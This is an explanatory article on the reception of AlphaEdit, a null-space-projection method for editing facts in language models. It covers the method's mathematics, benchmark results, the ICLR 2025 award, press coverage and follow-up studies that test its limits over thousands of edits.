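# Reception of AlphaEdit, the knowledge-editing method that won an ICLR 2025 Outstanding Paper Award

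## What AlphaEdit does and what its authors reported

AlphaEdit is a method for changing individual facts in a large language model without retraining it or altering the rest of its knowledge. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the National University of Singapore (NUS) released it in October 2024, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Junfeng Fang and Houcheng Jiang were equal first authors. The published version, *AlphaEdit* (2025), lists Xiang Wang and Xiangnan He as corresponding authors. The other four authors are Kun Wang, Yunshan Ma, Jie Shi and Tat-Seng Chua.

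### How a model stores facts and how researchers rewrite them

Language models learn facts in training, and some of those facts are wrong or become outdated. Retraining a large model for each correction costs too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change a few weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and leave the rest alone. This field is called knowledge editing, or model editing. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) mention uses such as keeping search models current with the news and giving a model specific knowledge of a company's products.

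AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method, a family that began with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To find where a model stores a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it tended to lose the answer, "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They repeated this across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Besides the expected effect just before the answer, they found a strong one in the middle layers at the last piece of the subject's name. Most of that effect ran through the feed-forward modules, the part of each layer that processes one word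 position at a time.

This tracing is a weaker guide to editing than the family's name suggests. The 2023 paper *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between the tracing effect at one layer of the model GPT-J and ROME's success there on 652 facts. ROME also worked well at nearly every layer the researchers tried. AlphaEdit draws on this line of work mostly for its account of how a feed-forward module stores information.

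In that picture, the module contains two matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a vector k, the key, which encodes something like "the Space Needle's location". The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give the value, a vector v = Wk that encodes "Seattle". To rewrite the fact, an editor computes the key, uses gradient descent to find a new value that makes the model produce the new answer, and adds a change Δ to W so that the old key gives the new value. But W is also used for many other facts, and a change that alters the output for one key will usually alter it for every other key that overlaps with it.

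ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT writes thousands in one pass and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two as versions of one objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME demands that the new key return exactly the new value; MEMIT settles for the best fit in the least-squares sense. Let the columns of K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and those of K₀ and V₀ the keys and values of the knowledge to preserve. MEMIT then looks for the Δ that minimizes

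‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the error on the old ones. MEMIT's implementation weights the second term by a constant, typically 15,000.

Any compromise between the two terms leaves some error on the old facts, and that error stays in W when the next batch of edits arrives. The damage therefore builds up during sequential editing, in which the same model is edited repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) documents this effect in GPT-J over a sample of 2,000 facts edited one by one with MEMIT. Scores on neighbouring facts fell continuously, and the model also lost earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

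Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *AlphaEdit*, blame the way earlier methods weight the two errors. They argue that these methods favour the new facts, so the model overfits to them, its internal representations drift, and eventually it can no longer write coherent text. In one of their examples, GPT-2 XL had to learn that Lower Assam, a region of India, is in Romania. After sequential editing with MEMIT, the model answered a prompt about travelling there with fragments that repeated "Mediterranean" over and over. After AlphaEdit, it wrote readable sentences about Romania, although one of them gave Bari as the Romanian capital.

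### The projection, step by step

AlphaEdit drops the second error term and permits only updates that have no effect on the preserved keys.

AlphaEdit first estimates K₀, because nobody has a list of everything a model knows. Fang and colleagues follow earlier practice and take 100,000 subject–relation–object facts from Wikipedia, whose keys become the columns of K₀. A matrix that wide is awkward to handle, so they multiply it by its transpose. The product K₀K₀ᵀ is square, with a side as long as a single key, and K₀K₀ᵀx = 0 exactly when the direction x is orthogonal to every preserved key. If x is orthogonal to every preserved key, then K₀ᵀx = 0, so K₀K₀ᵀx = 0. Conversely, if K₀K₀ᵀx = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx, the squared length of K₀ᵀx, is also zero, so x is orthogonal to every preserved key.

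Next they decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, perpendicular directions that each carry an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys extend along that direction. Where it is zero, the preserved keys have no component at all, and a weight change along that direction cannot touch them. These directions make up the null space. Eigenvalues in a real model are rarely exactly zero, so the authors discard every direction whose eigenvalue is above 0.01 and keep the rest as the columns of a matrix Û. The projector is

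P = ÛÛᵀ.

Multiplying a weight change by P removes every component outside the directions in Û. Because those directions are orthogonal to the preserved keys, PK₀ = 0, and the paper's guarantee follows in one line:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

Every preserved key returns the same value before and after the edit, however large Δ is. With the cut-off at 0.01, the values are only approximately equal, and only for knowledge that the Wikipedia sample represents.

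It remains to find the update itself. AlphaEdit minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages the change from disturbing earlier edits. Those earlier edits get a penalty and not the hard protection that the projection gives to K₀. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the gap between the values the new facts need and the values W now returns, the solution stands beside MEMIT's like this:

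Δ(MEMIT) = R K₁ᵀ (KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ(AlphaEdit) = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The formula drops the term K₀K₀ᵀ from the bracket and adds the projector P. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty on large changes. The authors advertise this change as a "single line of code". P depends on the model, not on the facts being edited, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits. The running time hardly changes. On LLaMA3, 100 CounterFact edits took 223.24 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.51 seconds with MEMIT.

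An example with two-number keys shows the mechanism. Let W = [2, 0], and let the preserved key be (1, 0), for which W returns 2. For the new key, (0.6, 0.8), W returns 1.2, and the edit should raise that to 2, so the gap is 0.8. If we leave out the regularization and ignore the preserved key, the smallest change that closes the gap is 0.8 × [0.6, 0.8] = [0.48, 0.64]. The matrix becomes [2.48, 0.64], which returns 2 for the new key but 2.48 for the preserved key, which should have stayed at 2.

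In the projected version, P keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first, because (0, 1) is the only direction orthogonal to (1, 0). The update can now use only the 0.8 in the new key's second position, so it must be [0, 1] to close the gap of 0.8. The matrix becomes [2, 1], which returns 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 for the new key and still returns 2 for the preserved one. AlphaEdit has to solve for the update inside the null space, because deleting the first coordinate of the plain update would leave [0, 0.64] and give an output of only 1.71. Avoiding the protected direction also makes the update longer than the plain one, with a length of 1 instead of 0.8.

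MEMIT's formula also gives [0, 1] here, because two keys in two dimensions can both have exactly the values they need, so the example isn't evidence against MEMIT. When there are far more preserved keys than dimensions, as in a real model, MEMIT has to balance errors across the keys.

### Two test sets and five scores

The authors tested the method mainly on CounterFact and ZsRE, the field's two standard datasets. In CounterFact, which was released with ROME, the model has to learn false statements. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), it holds 21,919 records, each with a true answer, a false replacement and several kinds of test prompt. One record changes the location of Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland. Its paraphrase prompts repeat the question after unrelated text, its neighbourhood prompts check that places such as Guadalajara are still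 placed in Mexico, and its generation prompts have the model continue a phrase like "Acolman Municipality's surroundings include".

ZsRE consists of questions and answers, such as which network first showed *Una Maid en Manhattan* (Telemundo). Each question comes with a rewording and an unrelated question. Meng and colleagues point out in the MEMIT paper that ZsRE requires the model to learn correct information.

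On CounterFact the scores work as follows:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model rates the new answer as more probable than the original one.
- **Generalization** is the same share on the paraphrases.
- **Specificity** is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model still prefers the true answer.
- **Fluency** measures the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in text that the edited model writes, and drops when the model repeats itself.
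- **Consistency** measures how closely the vocabulary of that text matches a Wikipedia text about the new answer.

ZsRE has no generation prompts, so it yields only the first three scores. These scores are also stricter on ZsRE, because the new answer must be the model's top choice, not just more likely than one alternative. Specificity on ZsRE is accuracy on the unrelated question, which is hard even for an unedited model (LLaMA3 scores 31.89).

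### What the authors measured

For the main experiment, Fang and colleagues drew 2,000 facts at random from each test set and edited them in 20 rounds of 100. They used LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion). Going by the sample command in the code's README, which is mirrored on Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaEdit* page, the LLaMA3 model was the instruction-tuned version. They compared AlphaEdit with seven other methods: ordinary fine-tuning; ROME; MEMIT; PRUNE and RECT, which limit the side effects of editing; and MEND and InstructEdit, which train a separate network to produce the edits. The table gives their CounterFact results on LLaMA3 for the unedited model and four of the methods.

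| LLaMA3 on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 | 635.23 | 24.14 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.33 | 67.79 | 46.63 | 233.72 | 8.77 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 | 437.43 | 6.58 |
| RECT | 66.05 | 63.62 | 61.41 | 526.62 | 20.54 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 622.49 | 32.40 |

On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.90 and MEMIT's was 65.65, a very large difference given that a model ranking the two answers at random would score about 50. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, later obtained nearly the same efficacy for AlphaEdit. Much of the gap, though, comes from the older methods' poor results on LLaMA3. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.55 and RECT 98.80, so AlphaEdit, at 99.75, was only about one point higher. On GPT2-XL, MEMIT scored 94.70 and AlphaEdit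 99.50.

Specificity is the most direct measure of whether AlphaEdit leaves other facts alone. AlphaEdit beat all seven rivals on all three models, but specificity on LLaMA3 still fell from 89.48 to 67.88, which means the share of neighbourhood prompts the model got wrong rose from about one in ten to about one in three. The drop was smaller on GPT-J, from 83.11 to 75.48. These drops are consistent with the proof, which concerns the keys in K₀, because the Wikipedia sample may not represent the places and people in the neighbourhood prompts. A further test in the preprint by Fang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they computed K₀ from only a tenth of the usual sample, efficacy on LLaMA3 fell by less than four points, but specificity fell to 56.12.

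To check whether editing harmed the model's general abilities, the authors tested LLaMA3 on six language tasks as the number of edits grew to 3,000. The tasks included sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and the multi-subject exam MMLU. AlphaEdit kept scores close to the original model's throughout, while scores with the other methods were approaching zero after 2,000 edits. The preprint reports that AlphaEdit retained 98.48% of the model's general ability on average, but the same passage in the published version omits this figure.

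The results in the preprint's appendix are less favorable to AlphaEdit, though it usually still outperformed the other methods. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged, had better specificity on LLaMA3 (72.23), but its edits hardly carried over to paraphrases. On the small model phi-1.5, AlphaEdit's efficacy was only 70.79. On MQuAKE, which tests whether a model can reason from an edited fact to its consequences, AlphaEdit scored 5.03 with GPT-J and MEMIT scored 3.35, so the model seldom reached the conclusions that depend on an edit, even though it almost always answered the direct question correctly.

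### The 36.7% figure

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 36.7%, but the authors describe it differently in different places. In the abstract, it is the gain that "most locating-then-editing methods" get from adding the projection. In the introduction, it is AlphaEdit's lead over the best-performing baseline. In the preprint's conclusion, the figure is 36.4% and is again a gain for existing methods, in "editing capabilities".

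These are separate quantities, and the results section has different numbers for both. When Fang and colleagues added the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, editing performance rose by 28.24% on average and general ability by 42.65%. They reported that AlphaEdit beat the best baseline by 12.54% in efficacy and 16.78% in generalization, and by 32.85% and 30.60% respectively on LLaMA3.

Both LLaMA3 numbers are differences in percentage points between AlphaEdit and RECT on CounterFact, but RECT was not the best baseline there. Fine-tuning scored higher than RECT on both measures, though it severely damaged fluency, and AlphaEdit's leads over fine-tuning are smaller, at 15.57 and 26.43 points. The 18.33% improvement in text quality that the authors cite for GPT2-XL likewise equals AlphaEdit's lead over RECT in consistency, where MEMIT scored higher than RECT. Against the strongest baseline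 in each column of the published results, AlphaEdit's lead over the three models and two test sets averages 7.8 points in efficacy and 10.6 in generalization.

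## The ICLR award, press coverage and adoption by other researchers

AlphaEdit received four peer-review scores of 8 out of 10, according to a table of ICLR 2025 decisions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Only 19 of the roughly 11,500 entries in the table have a higher mean score. The authors submitted the paper in the category of alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations.

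All four reviewers gave AlphaEdit an 8. Such agreement is fairly common at ICLR, because a reviewer who liked a paper could give it only a 6, an 8 or a 10. At least 80 other papers also averaged 8, more than 60 of them with straight 8s. All four reviewers clearly wanted to accept AlphaEdit, but none gave it the top mark. The scores don't show what the reviewers questioned or how the authors replied. Conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so high scores mean that specialists found the paper convincing as written, which is weaker evidence than a check of its results.

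### How the committee chose

A separate committee judged the Outstanding Paper Awards. Its nine members were Cordelia Schmid, Guy Van den Broeck, Jun Zhu, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Lihong Li, Luke Zettlemoyer, Natasha Jaques, Tao Yu and Yarin Gal (ICLR, 2025). They started with 36 papers that had exceptional scores or were recommended by an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of submissions. Committee members did preliminary reviews to pick the finalists. All nine then read the finalists and ranked them on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, exceptional writing and experimental rigor. The program chairs confirmed the outcome, which was three Outstanding Papers and three honorable mentions.

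AlphaEdit more likely reached the short list through a recommendation from its area chair than through its scores alone, since 19 papers had a higher mean score and dozens had the same one. The committee did not choose the winners by score alone either. Of the other two winners, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had the highest mean in the table (9.5), but *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* averaged 8, like AlphaEdit, with individual scores from 6 to 10. Of the honorable mentions, only the paper on the image and video model SAM 2 is among the first hundred in the table.

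Few papers win the award. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025, according to UBC Computer Science's *Outstanding Paper ICLR 2025* (2025), a notice about another of the winners. The nine experts on the award committee compared only 36 of these papers, so they didn't judge AlphaEdit against the rest.

ICLR did not explain why it chose AlphaEdit. The announcement lists only the paper's title and authors, and the press release that ICLR (2025) issued on 23 April adds the abstract, which includes the 36.7% figure. ICLR may have chosen the paper because its short proof and "single line of additional code" fit the criteria of theoretical insight and practical impact, but this is a guess. Fang and colleagues also had an oral presentation, which ICLR gives to a small fraction of accepted papers.

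None of this involved repeating the experiments. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* came out in June 2026, fourteen months after the award.

### Coverage by the authors' universities

NUS publicized the award twice. Its school of computing first congratulated Tat-Seng Chua on "his paper" in *Prof Chua Tat Seng Receives Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025* (NUS Computing, 2025), which named no co-author. A longer feature on 4 June, *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (NUS Computing, 2025), describes AlphaEdit as Chua's work in collaboration with researchers from USTC but credits "the NUS researchers" with the tests.

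That gives NUS more credit than the author affiliations support. The published paper lists five of the eight authors at USTC, including both first authors and both corresponding authors. One version of the preprint places Junfeng Fang at NUS, which makes the split four and four, but the other first author and both corresponding authors are still at USTC.

In its feature, NUS Computing presents 36.7% as AlphaEdit's lead over the next-best method on LLaMA3, but the paper gives that figure as an average and reports smaller leads for LLaMA3. According to the feature, the researchers improved MEMIT and ROME by adding the projection, whereas the paper's results for that experiment cover MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. NUS Computing also writes that an edit "leaves everything else untouched", although specificity on LLaMA3 fell by more than twenty points in the paper's experiment.

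NUS Computing suggests that AlphaEdit could add new drug interactions to a medical model, teach a legal chatbot about a new ruling, adapt a tutoring model to each student, or give a journalist's writing assistant the latest corrections. The paper tested none of these uses. Its main experiments used CounterFact's false statements and ZsRE's short questions. A legal assistant would have a harder task, because a new ruling matters mostly for what follows from it in other cases. The preprint's nearest test of this is MQuAKE, where the edited model seldom drew the right conclusions.

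USTC seems to have publicized the award much less. Its Lab for Data Science, which Xiangnan He leads, has a page for the paper by Fang and colleagues with the abstract and the words "In ICLR 2025", but no mention of the award. The lab's profile of him lists honors for his work on recommender systems and leaves out AlphaEdit. Searches in Chinese for the authors' names, the university and the award found no USTC announcement, no report in Science Net or the technology press, and no public comment by Xiangnan He on the work.

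### Use by other researchers

Other researchers took up AlphaEdit well before the award. EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit from Zhejiang University that runs many editing methods through one interface, added it on 24 October 2024, the same month the preprint appeared. EasyEdit's developers also use AlphaEdit in a demonstration notebook that switches a model's answer about the US president from Biden to Trump and back.

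The EasyEdit toolkit includes AlphaEdit, which makes the method easier to run and compare with others. AlphaEdit is one of 19 methods in the toolkit's compatibility table, where it is marked as compatible with two of eight model families, compared with seven for MEMIT. The two teams also have ties. The AlphaEdit paper thanks EasyEdit, and Ningyu Zhang of the EasyEdit team later wrote AnyEdit with several of AlphaEdit's authors. AnyEdit edits longer passages of text instead of single facts. When the EasyEdit team, which includes Zhang, added it in July 2025, they counted it among the "currently most popular" methods for that task.

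The AlphaEdit code had a modest following on GitHub at the time of the award. On 22 April 2025, Fang and colleagues' repository had 93 stars (bookmarks by users), seven forks (copies that others had made to work on) and ten open issues. These counts predate most of the attention the award could have brought, so they are a poor guide to later use. Fang and colleagues built the code on the public code for MEMIT and EMMET, a batched version of ROME, which helps anyone who already works with those methods. They also supply the matrix of preserved keys for LLaMA3, so users don't have to compute it from Wikipedia, but the experiments still need a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

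Papers that measure new methods against AlphaEdit are better evidence of adoption. Paper Notes' *Knowledge Editing*, a page of summaries of recent research, lists AlphaEdit as the "strong baseline" that the ICLR 2026 method SUIT was compared with. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on AlphaEdit, loosening the null-space constraint to handle edits that conflict with preserved knowledge. Wanli Yang, a doctoral student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists an invitation to give a tutorial on model editing with Fang at NLPCC 2025, a Chinese conference on language processing.

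A baseline has to be well known and hard enough to beat that doing so earns a publication, and AlphaEdit evidently is both. But researchers can use a method as a baseline for years without anyone relying on it, and many of the papers that use AlphaEdit this way were written to report its weaknesses.

None of this material documents the use of AlphaEdit in a commercial product. NUS Computing writes that companies "could potentially" improve their models with it but names no company that has, though the school would have had good reason to mention one. A company could still be using the method without saying so, since the code is public.

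### The projection before and after AlphaEdit

The idea of using a null space to protect old knowledge predates AlphaEdit. PKU ML Agent Group's *Null Space in Continual Learning* (2025), a set of Chinese seminar slides from a month after the award, discusses AlphaEdit alongside Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for continual learning. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones.

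Adam-NSCL and AlphaEdit share most of their mathematics. If the rows of X are the inputs that a layer received on an earlier task, a weight change D does not change the layer's outputs for those inputs when XD = 0. Adam-NSCL therefore projects each training step into the null space of X. Like AlphaEdit, it finds that null space from a smaller square matrix, XᵀX, and includes directions that are only approximately null. AlphaEdit's addition was to apply the projection to locate-then-edit methods, which compute the whole update with one formula instead of a series of training steps.

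The projection has since moved into safety work. NUS Computing's feature mentions improving safety without reducing performance as a possible use, and in the same month Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, proposed a way to do it. Their starting point is activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it is running and leaves its weights alone. To make a model refuse harmful requests, an operator takes the average difference between its states when it refuses and when it complies. This gives a refusal vector r, and adding it to a state h pushes the model toward refusing:

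h′ = h + λr,

where λ sets the strength. The trouble is that r goes into every prompt, so the model may also refuse to say who created Superman.

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the prompt:

h′ = h + λΔPh.

Here P is a null-space projector as in AlphaEdit, computed from the model's states on a sample of harmless prompts. For those prompts Ph is close to zero, so almost nothing changes. For harmful prompts, whose states form the columns of a matrix M, the added vector should come out as r. With R as a matrix whose columns are all copies of r, Sheng and colleagues choose Δ by regularized least squares:

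‖ΔPM − R‖² + α‖ΔP‖².

This objective is nearly the same as AlphaEdit's. Harmful prompts replace the new facts, harmless prompts replace the preserved ones, and only the penalty for disturbing earlier edits is missing. The protection has the same limit, because it covers harmless prompts only to the extent that the sample represents them.

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse a range of jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) more reliably than other steering methods did, and largely preserved the models' general abilities. However, AlphaSteer is a weak sign of independent adoption because Fang, Xiang Wang and Chua co-wrote both papers.

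Outside testing has been less favorable. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which introduces a rival method, reimplemented AlphaSteer and varied the steering strength on three models to compare each method's effect with its loss of general ability, measured by MMLU. As in most comparisons in this field, the testers' own method did better. It had the better trade-off on all three models, and AlphaSteer fell furthest behind on Qwen 2.5 (7B). The paper also argues that AlphaSteer is harder to inspect because its behavior depends on three linked estimates, while the rival method assigns each token a single number that shows how strongly it triggered the steering.

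## Whether the null-space guarantee holds over many edits

AlphaEdit's theorem is mathematically correct, but NUS Computing overstated it, and so did Fang and colleagues, who conclude that "both the preserved knowledge and the previously updated knowledge remain unaffected". The proof covers only a sample of the preserved knowledge and none of the earlier edits.

### What the theorem covers

For a fact outside the Wikipedia sample, the guarantee protects only the part of its key that is a linear combination of the sampled keys. Suppose an edit moves Acolman Municipality to Poland, and the key for a prompt about Guadalajara has a small component outside the sampled directions. AlphaEdit can change the output along that component. If the change is large enough, the model starts to rank Poland above the correct country for Guadalajara too, and specificity falls even though the theorem still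 holds.

The theorem also covers only one matrix at a time, but AlphaEdit edits five layers of LLaMA3 (layers 4 to 8). The key that reaches layer 5 depends on the output of layer 4 and the attention modules. If an edit in layer 4 changes the output for a word that the sample doesn't represent, attention can carry the change to other words in the prompt. Layer 5 would still return the old value for the key in K₀, but it now receives a slightly different key.

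Earlier edits have only the penalty term to protect them, and it competes with the need to fit the new facts.

### How a small leak grows

The eigenvalue cutoff makes the guarantee only approximate, and the errors can add up. If the preserved keys are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), for example, K₀K₀ᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.005. The second eigenvalue is below the cutoff of 0.01, so AlphaEdit treats the direction (0, 1) as part of the null space, although both keys have a small component along it.

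With W = [2, 0], both keys return 2. The update [0, 1] shifts their outputs by 0.05 and −0.05, to 2.05 and 1.95, which a model would probably tolerate. But 100 such updates in the same direction shift the outputs by 5 and −5, to 7 and −3.

The general rule is

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖²,

where ΔP is now the sum of all updates so far. The leak therefore stays small as long as the accumulated weight change does. The example is a worst case, since real updates point in many directions and partly cancel out.

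*LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much editing changes real models' outputs for keys that should be preserved. Its "preservation loss" is ‖WK₀ − V₀‖², where W is the current matrix and K₀ and V₀ come from the unedited model. If the guarantee were exact for those keys, the loss would stay at zero under AlphaEdit. Instead it kept growing over 10,000 edits, as it did with the older methods. Shifting keys between layers can't explain this, because the measure keeps the old keys fixed. The remaining explanations are the projector's cutoff or a difference between the sample tested and the one used to build the projector.

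### Edits that conflict with preserved facts

The projection can also protect a fact that the user wants to change. If the fact's key k is in K₀, then Pk = 0 and no permitted update can change the answer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues worked out the intermediate cases in *AlphaEdit+*. They define the conflict s as the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the new key and any preserved key. For a single edit with a key of length 1, the share of the gap that remains after editing is

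λ / (λ + 1 − s²),

where λ is the weight of the penalty on large changes, about 0.1 in this case. With no conflict, 9% of the gap remains. At s = 0.9 it is 34%, and at s = 1 the edit has no effect.

The formula can understate the problem when a new key combines several preserved keys without closely resembling any of them. For example, if the preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the new key (0.71, 0.71, 0) has a conflict of 0.71. The formula predicts that 17% of the gap will remain, but all of it does, because the key's projection onto the null space is zero.

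To test this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets with 3,500 examples in total. Between the easiest and hardest groups in each dataset, AlphaEdit's scores fell by an average of 11.82% for edits that conflict with preserved knowledge, 10.59% for edits that conflict with earlier edits, and 5.76% for edits whose target values are far from what the model currently returns. These drops are much smaller than the complete failure that the formula gives at s = 1.

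AlphaEdit+ makes three changes to AlphaEdit. First, it allows edits along some of the protected directions, adding those that matter least to the preserved keys first, until the objective stops improving. This deliberately gives up part of the null-space guarantee. Second, it lowers the penalty for disturbing earlier edits that conflict with the new ones. Third, it approaches distant target values in stages.

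On the dataset of edits that conflict with preserved knowledge, efficacy rose from 87.75 with AlphaEdit to 95.55 with AlphaEdit+ on LLaMA3, and from 78.67 to 98.69 on GPT2-XL. The gain on ordinary CounterFact facts was smaller, from 92.50 to 96.75 on LLaMA3 after 200 sequential edits, which are too few to show whether the remedy lasts. An edit counts as successful here only if the new answer is the model's top choice, so these scores are not comparable with AlphaEdit's original CounterFact results. AlphaEdit+ is also slower (711 seconds against 444 for CounterFact on GPT2-XL) and needs a validation set to choose among candidate solutions.

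### Limited room for new facts

A fixed null space has a limited number of dimensions, and every edit has to be made within them. In the earlier example with the preserved key (1, 0), only the second weight can change. The first edit turned W into [2, 1], so that the key (0.6, 0.8) returned 2. Suppose a second fact has the key (0.8, 0.6), which returns 2.2 and should return 3. The second weight has to rise from 1 to 2.33, and the first edited fact then returns 3.07 instead of 2. The preserved key's output doesn't change, but no value of the second weight gives the correct output for both edited facts.

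In a real model the null space has many more dimensions, so the conflict is gradual. A second formula from Liu, Zhang and colleagues covers a new edit and one earlier edit whose keys both lie entirely in the null space. With λ at 0.2, 17% of the new edit's gap remains if the two keys are unrelated, and 55% remains if they are identical.

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, respond by updating the projector P after each batch. They find the directions that the new keys occupy within the current null space and remove them from P. Later updates can't use those directions, so earlier edits get the same kind of protection as K₀, and the penalty term is no longer needed. Each batch still uses up some of the null space, though facts with similar keys can share directions.

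Lyu and colleagues call AlphaEdit's fault "null-space drift" and illustrate it with the size of PKₚ, which becomes several orders of magnitude larger under AlphaEdit than under EvoEdit. This is weak evidence of damage, because Kₚ gains columns with every edit, which makes PKₚ grow whenever P stays fixed, and EvoEdit is designed to keep PKₚ small.

Their retention test is more convincing. They edited LLaMA3 one fact at a time and checked the first 100 facts immediately and again after 2,000 edits. Accuracy on those facts fell by 53% for the original prompts and 34% for paraphrases under AlphaEdit, compared with 2% and 7% under EvoEdit. AlphaEdit's penalty evidently did not protect early edits well in this setting.

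The DeltaEdit method also targets interference between updates. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues, it attributes the problem to noise that accumulates as updates are superimposed, and it uses orthogonality constraints that adapt during editing.

### Runs of 10,000 edits

Three teams with competing methods ran AlphaEdit on LLaMA3 for 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, five times as many as in the original main experiment. One team, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), presents its method, ENCORE, in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. The table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity, in that order.

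| Test on LLaMA3, CounterFact | Edits | AlphaEdit | Competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 98.90 / 94.22 / 67.88 | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | 10,000 | 72.67 / 63.44 / 52.90 | ENCORE: 88.77 / 78.19 / 60.07 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 72.60 / 61.97 / 52.98 | LyapLock: 94.61 / 81.68 / 69.01 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10,000 | 66.78 / 58.27 / 51.79 | EvoEdit: 98.29 / 91.21 / 63.91 |

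A specificity of 52 means the edited model ranked the true answer above the false one on only 52% of neighbourhood prompts, where random ranking would give 50%. Wang and colleagues also tested general language tasks after every 1,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, LLaMA3's scores were near zero with AlphaEdit and with every other baseline.

The three teams report similar results for AlphaEdit, but their results are not fully independent. At 10,000 edits, Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuning results match Wang and colleagues' to within 0.01 point in efficacy, generalization and specificity. One team may have reused the other's numbers, or both may have run the same code on the same facts. At 2,000 edits, Lyu and colleagues' LLaMA3 figures for AlphaEdit and the older methods are the same as in the AlphaEdit paper, which suggests copying. Their MEMIT row for the model Qwen2.5 also repeats the LLaMA3 row,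 almost certainly by mistake.

All three teams also had a reason to choose a number of edits at which AlphaEdit fails and their own method doesn't. At 2,000 edits on LLaMA3, EvoEdit led by only 0.77 points in efficacy and 2.11 in specificity. Suresh and Hariharan, who set out to replicate AlphaEdit, also ran 10,000 edits.

The decline also depends on the model and the dataset. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL, Wang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 92.42 for AlphaEdit, not far below LyapLock's 94.76. On ZsRE with LLaMA3, AlphaEdit had a generalization of 87.16, and its specificity was 30.39, down from 31.83 before editing. The collapse on CounterFact with LLaMA3 is therefore one of AlphaEdit's worst cases, but AlphaEdit also did poorly on ZsRE with GPT2-XL, where its efficacy was 55.33 and LyapLock's was 84.96.

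LyapLock goes back to MEMIT's weighted compromise between old and new facts, but adjusts the weight during the run. It limits the average preservation loss to a set multiple of the loss after the first edit. A running counter rises when the loss exceeds the limit and falls when it drops below, and a higher counter gives the old facts more weight in the next update. This allows small errors on preserved facts but keeps them from accumulating. Wang and colleagues report that LLaMA3 kept its general abilities after 20,000 edits.

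### Causes outside the projection

Gupta and colleagues found two problems that the theorem doesn't address. The first arises before the projection, when gradient descent searches for a value that makes the model produce the new answer. The search continues after the new answer has become the model's top choice, so the model ends up too confident in it. Before editing, LLaMA3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it knew. After editing with AlphaEdit, it assigned 0.75 to the edited facts. For GPT2-XL, the figures were 0.39 and 0.98.

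Their remedy is to stop the search once the new answer is the most probable word for every prompt used in the search. With this change alone, AlphaEdit's efficacy after 10,000 edits on LLaMA3 rose from 72.67 to 88.43, and its generalization from 63.44 to 82.08. It then nearly matched ENCORE in efficacy and beat it in generalization, though its specificity was still lower (56.5 against 60.07). Much of AlphaEdit's decline in this test thus came from how it computed the target values, and a user could reduce that decline without replacing the projection.

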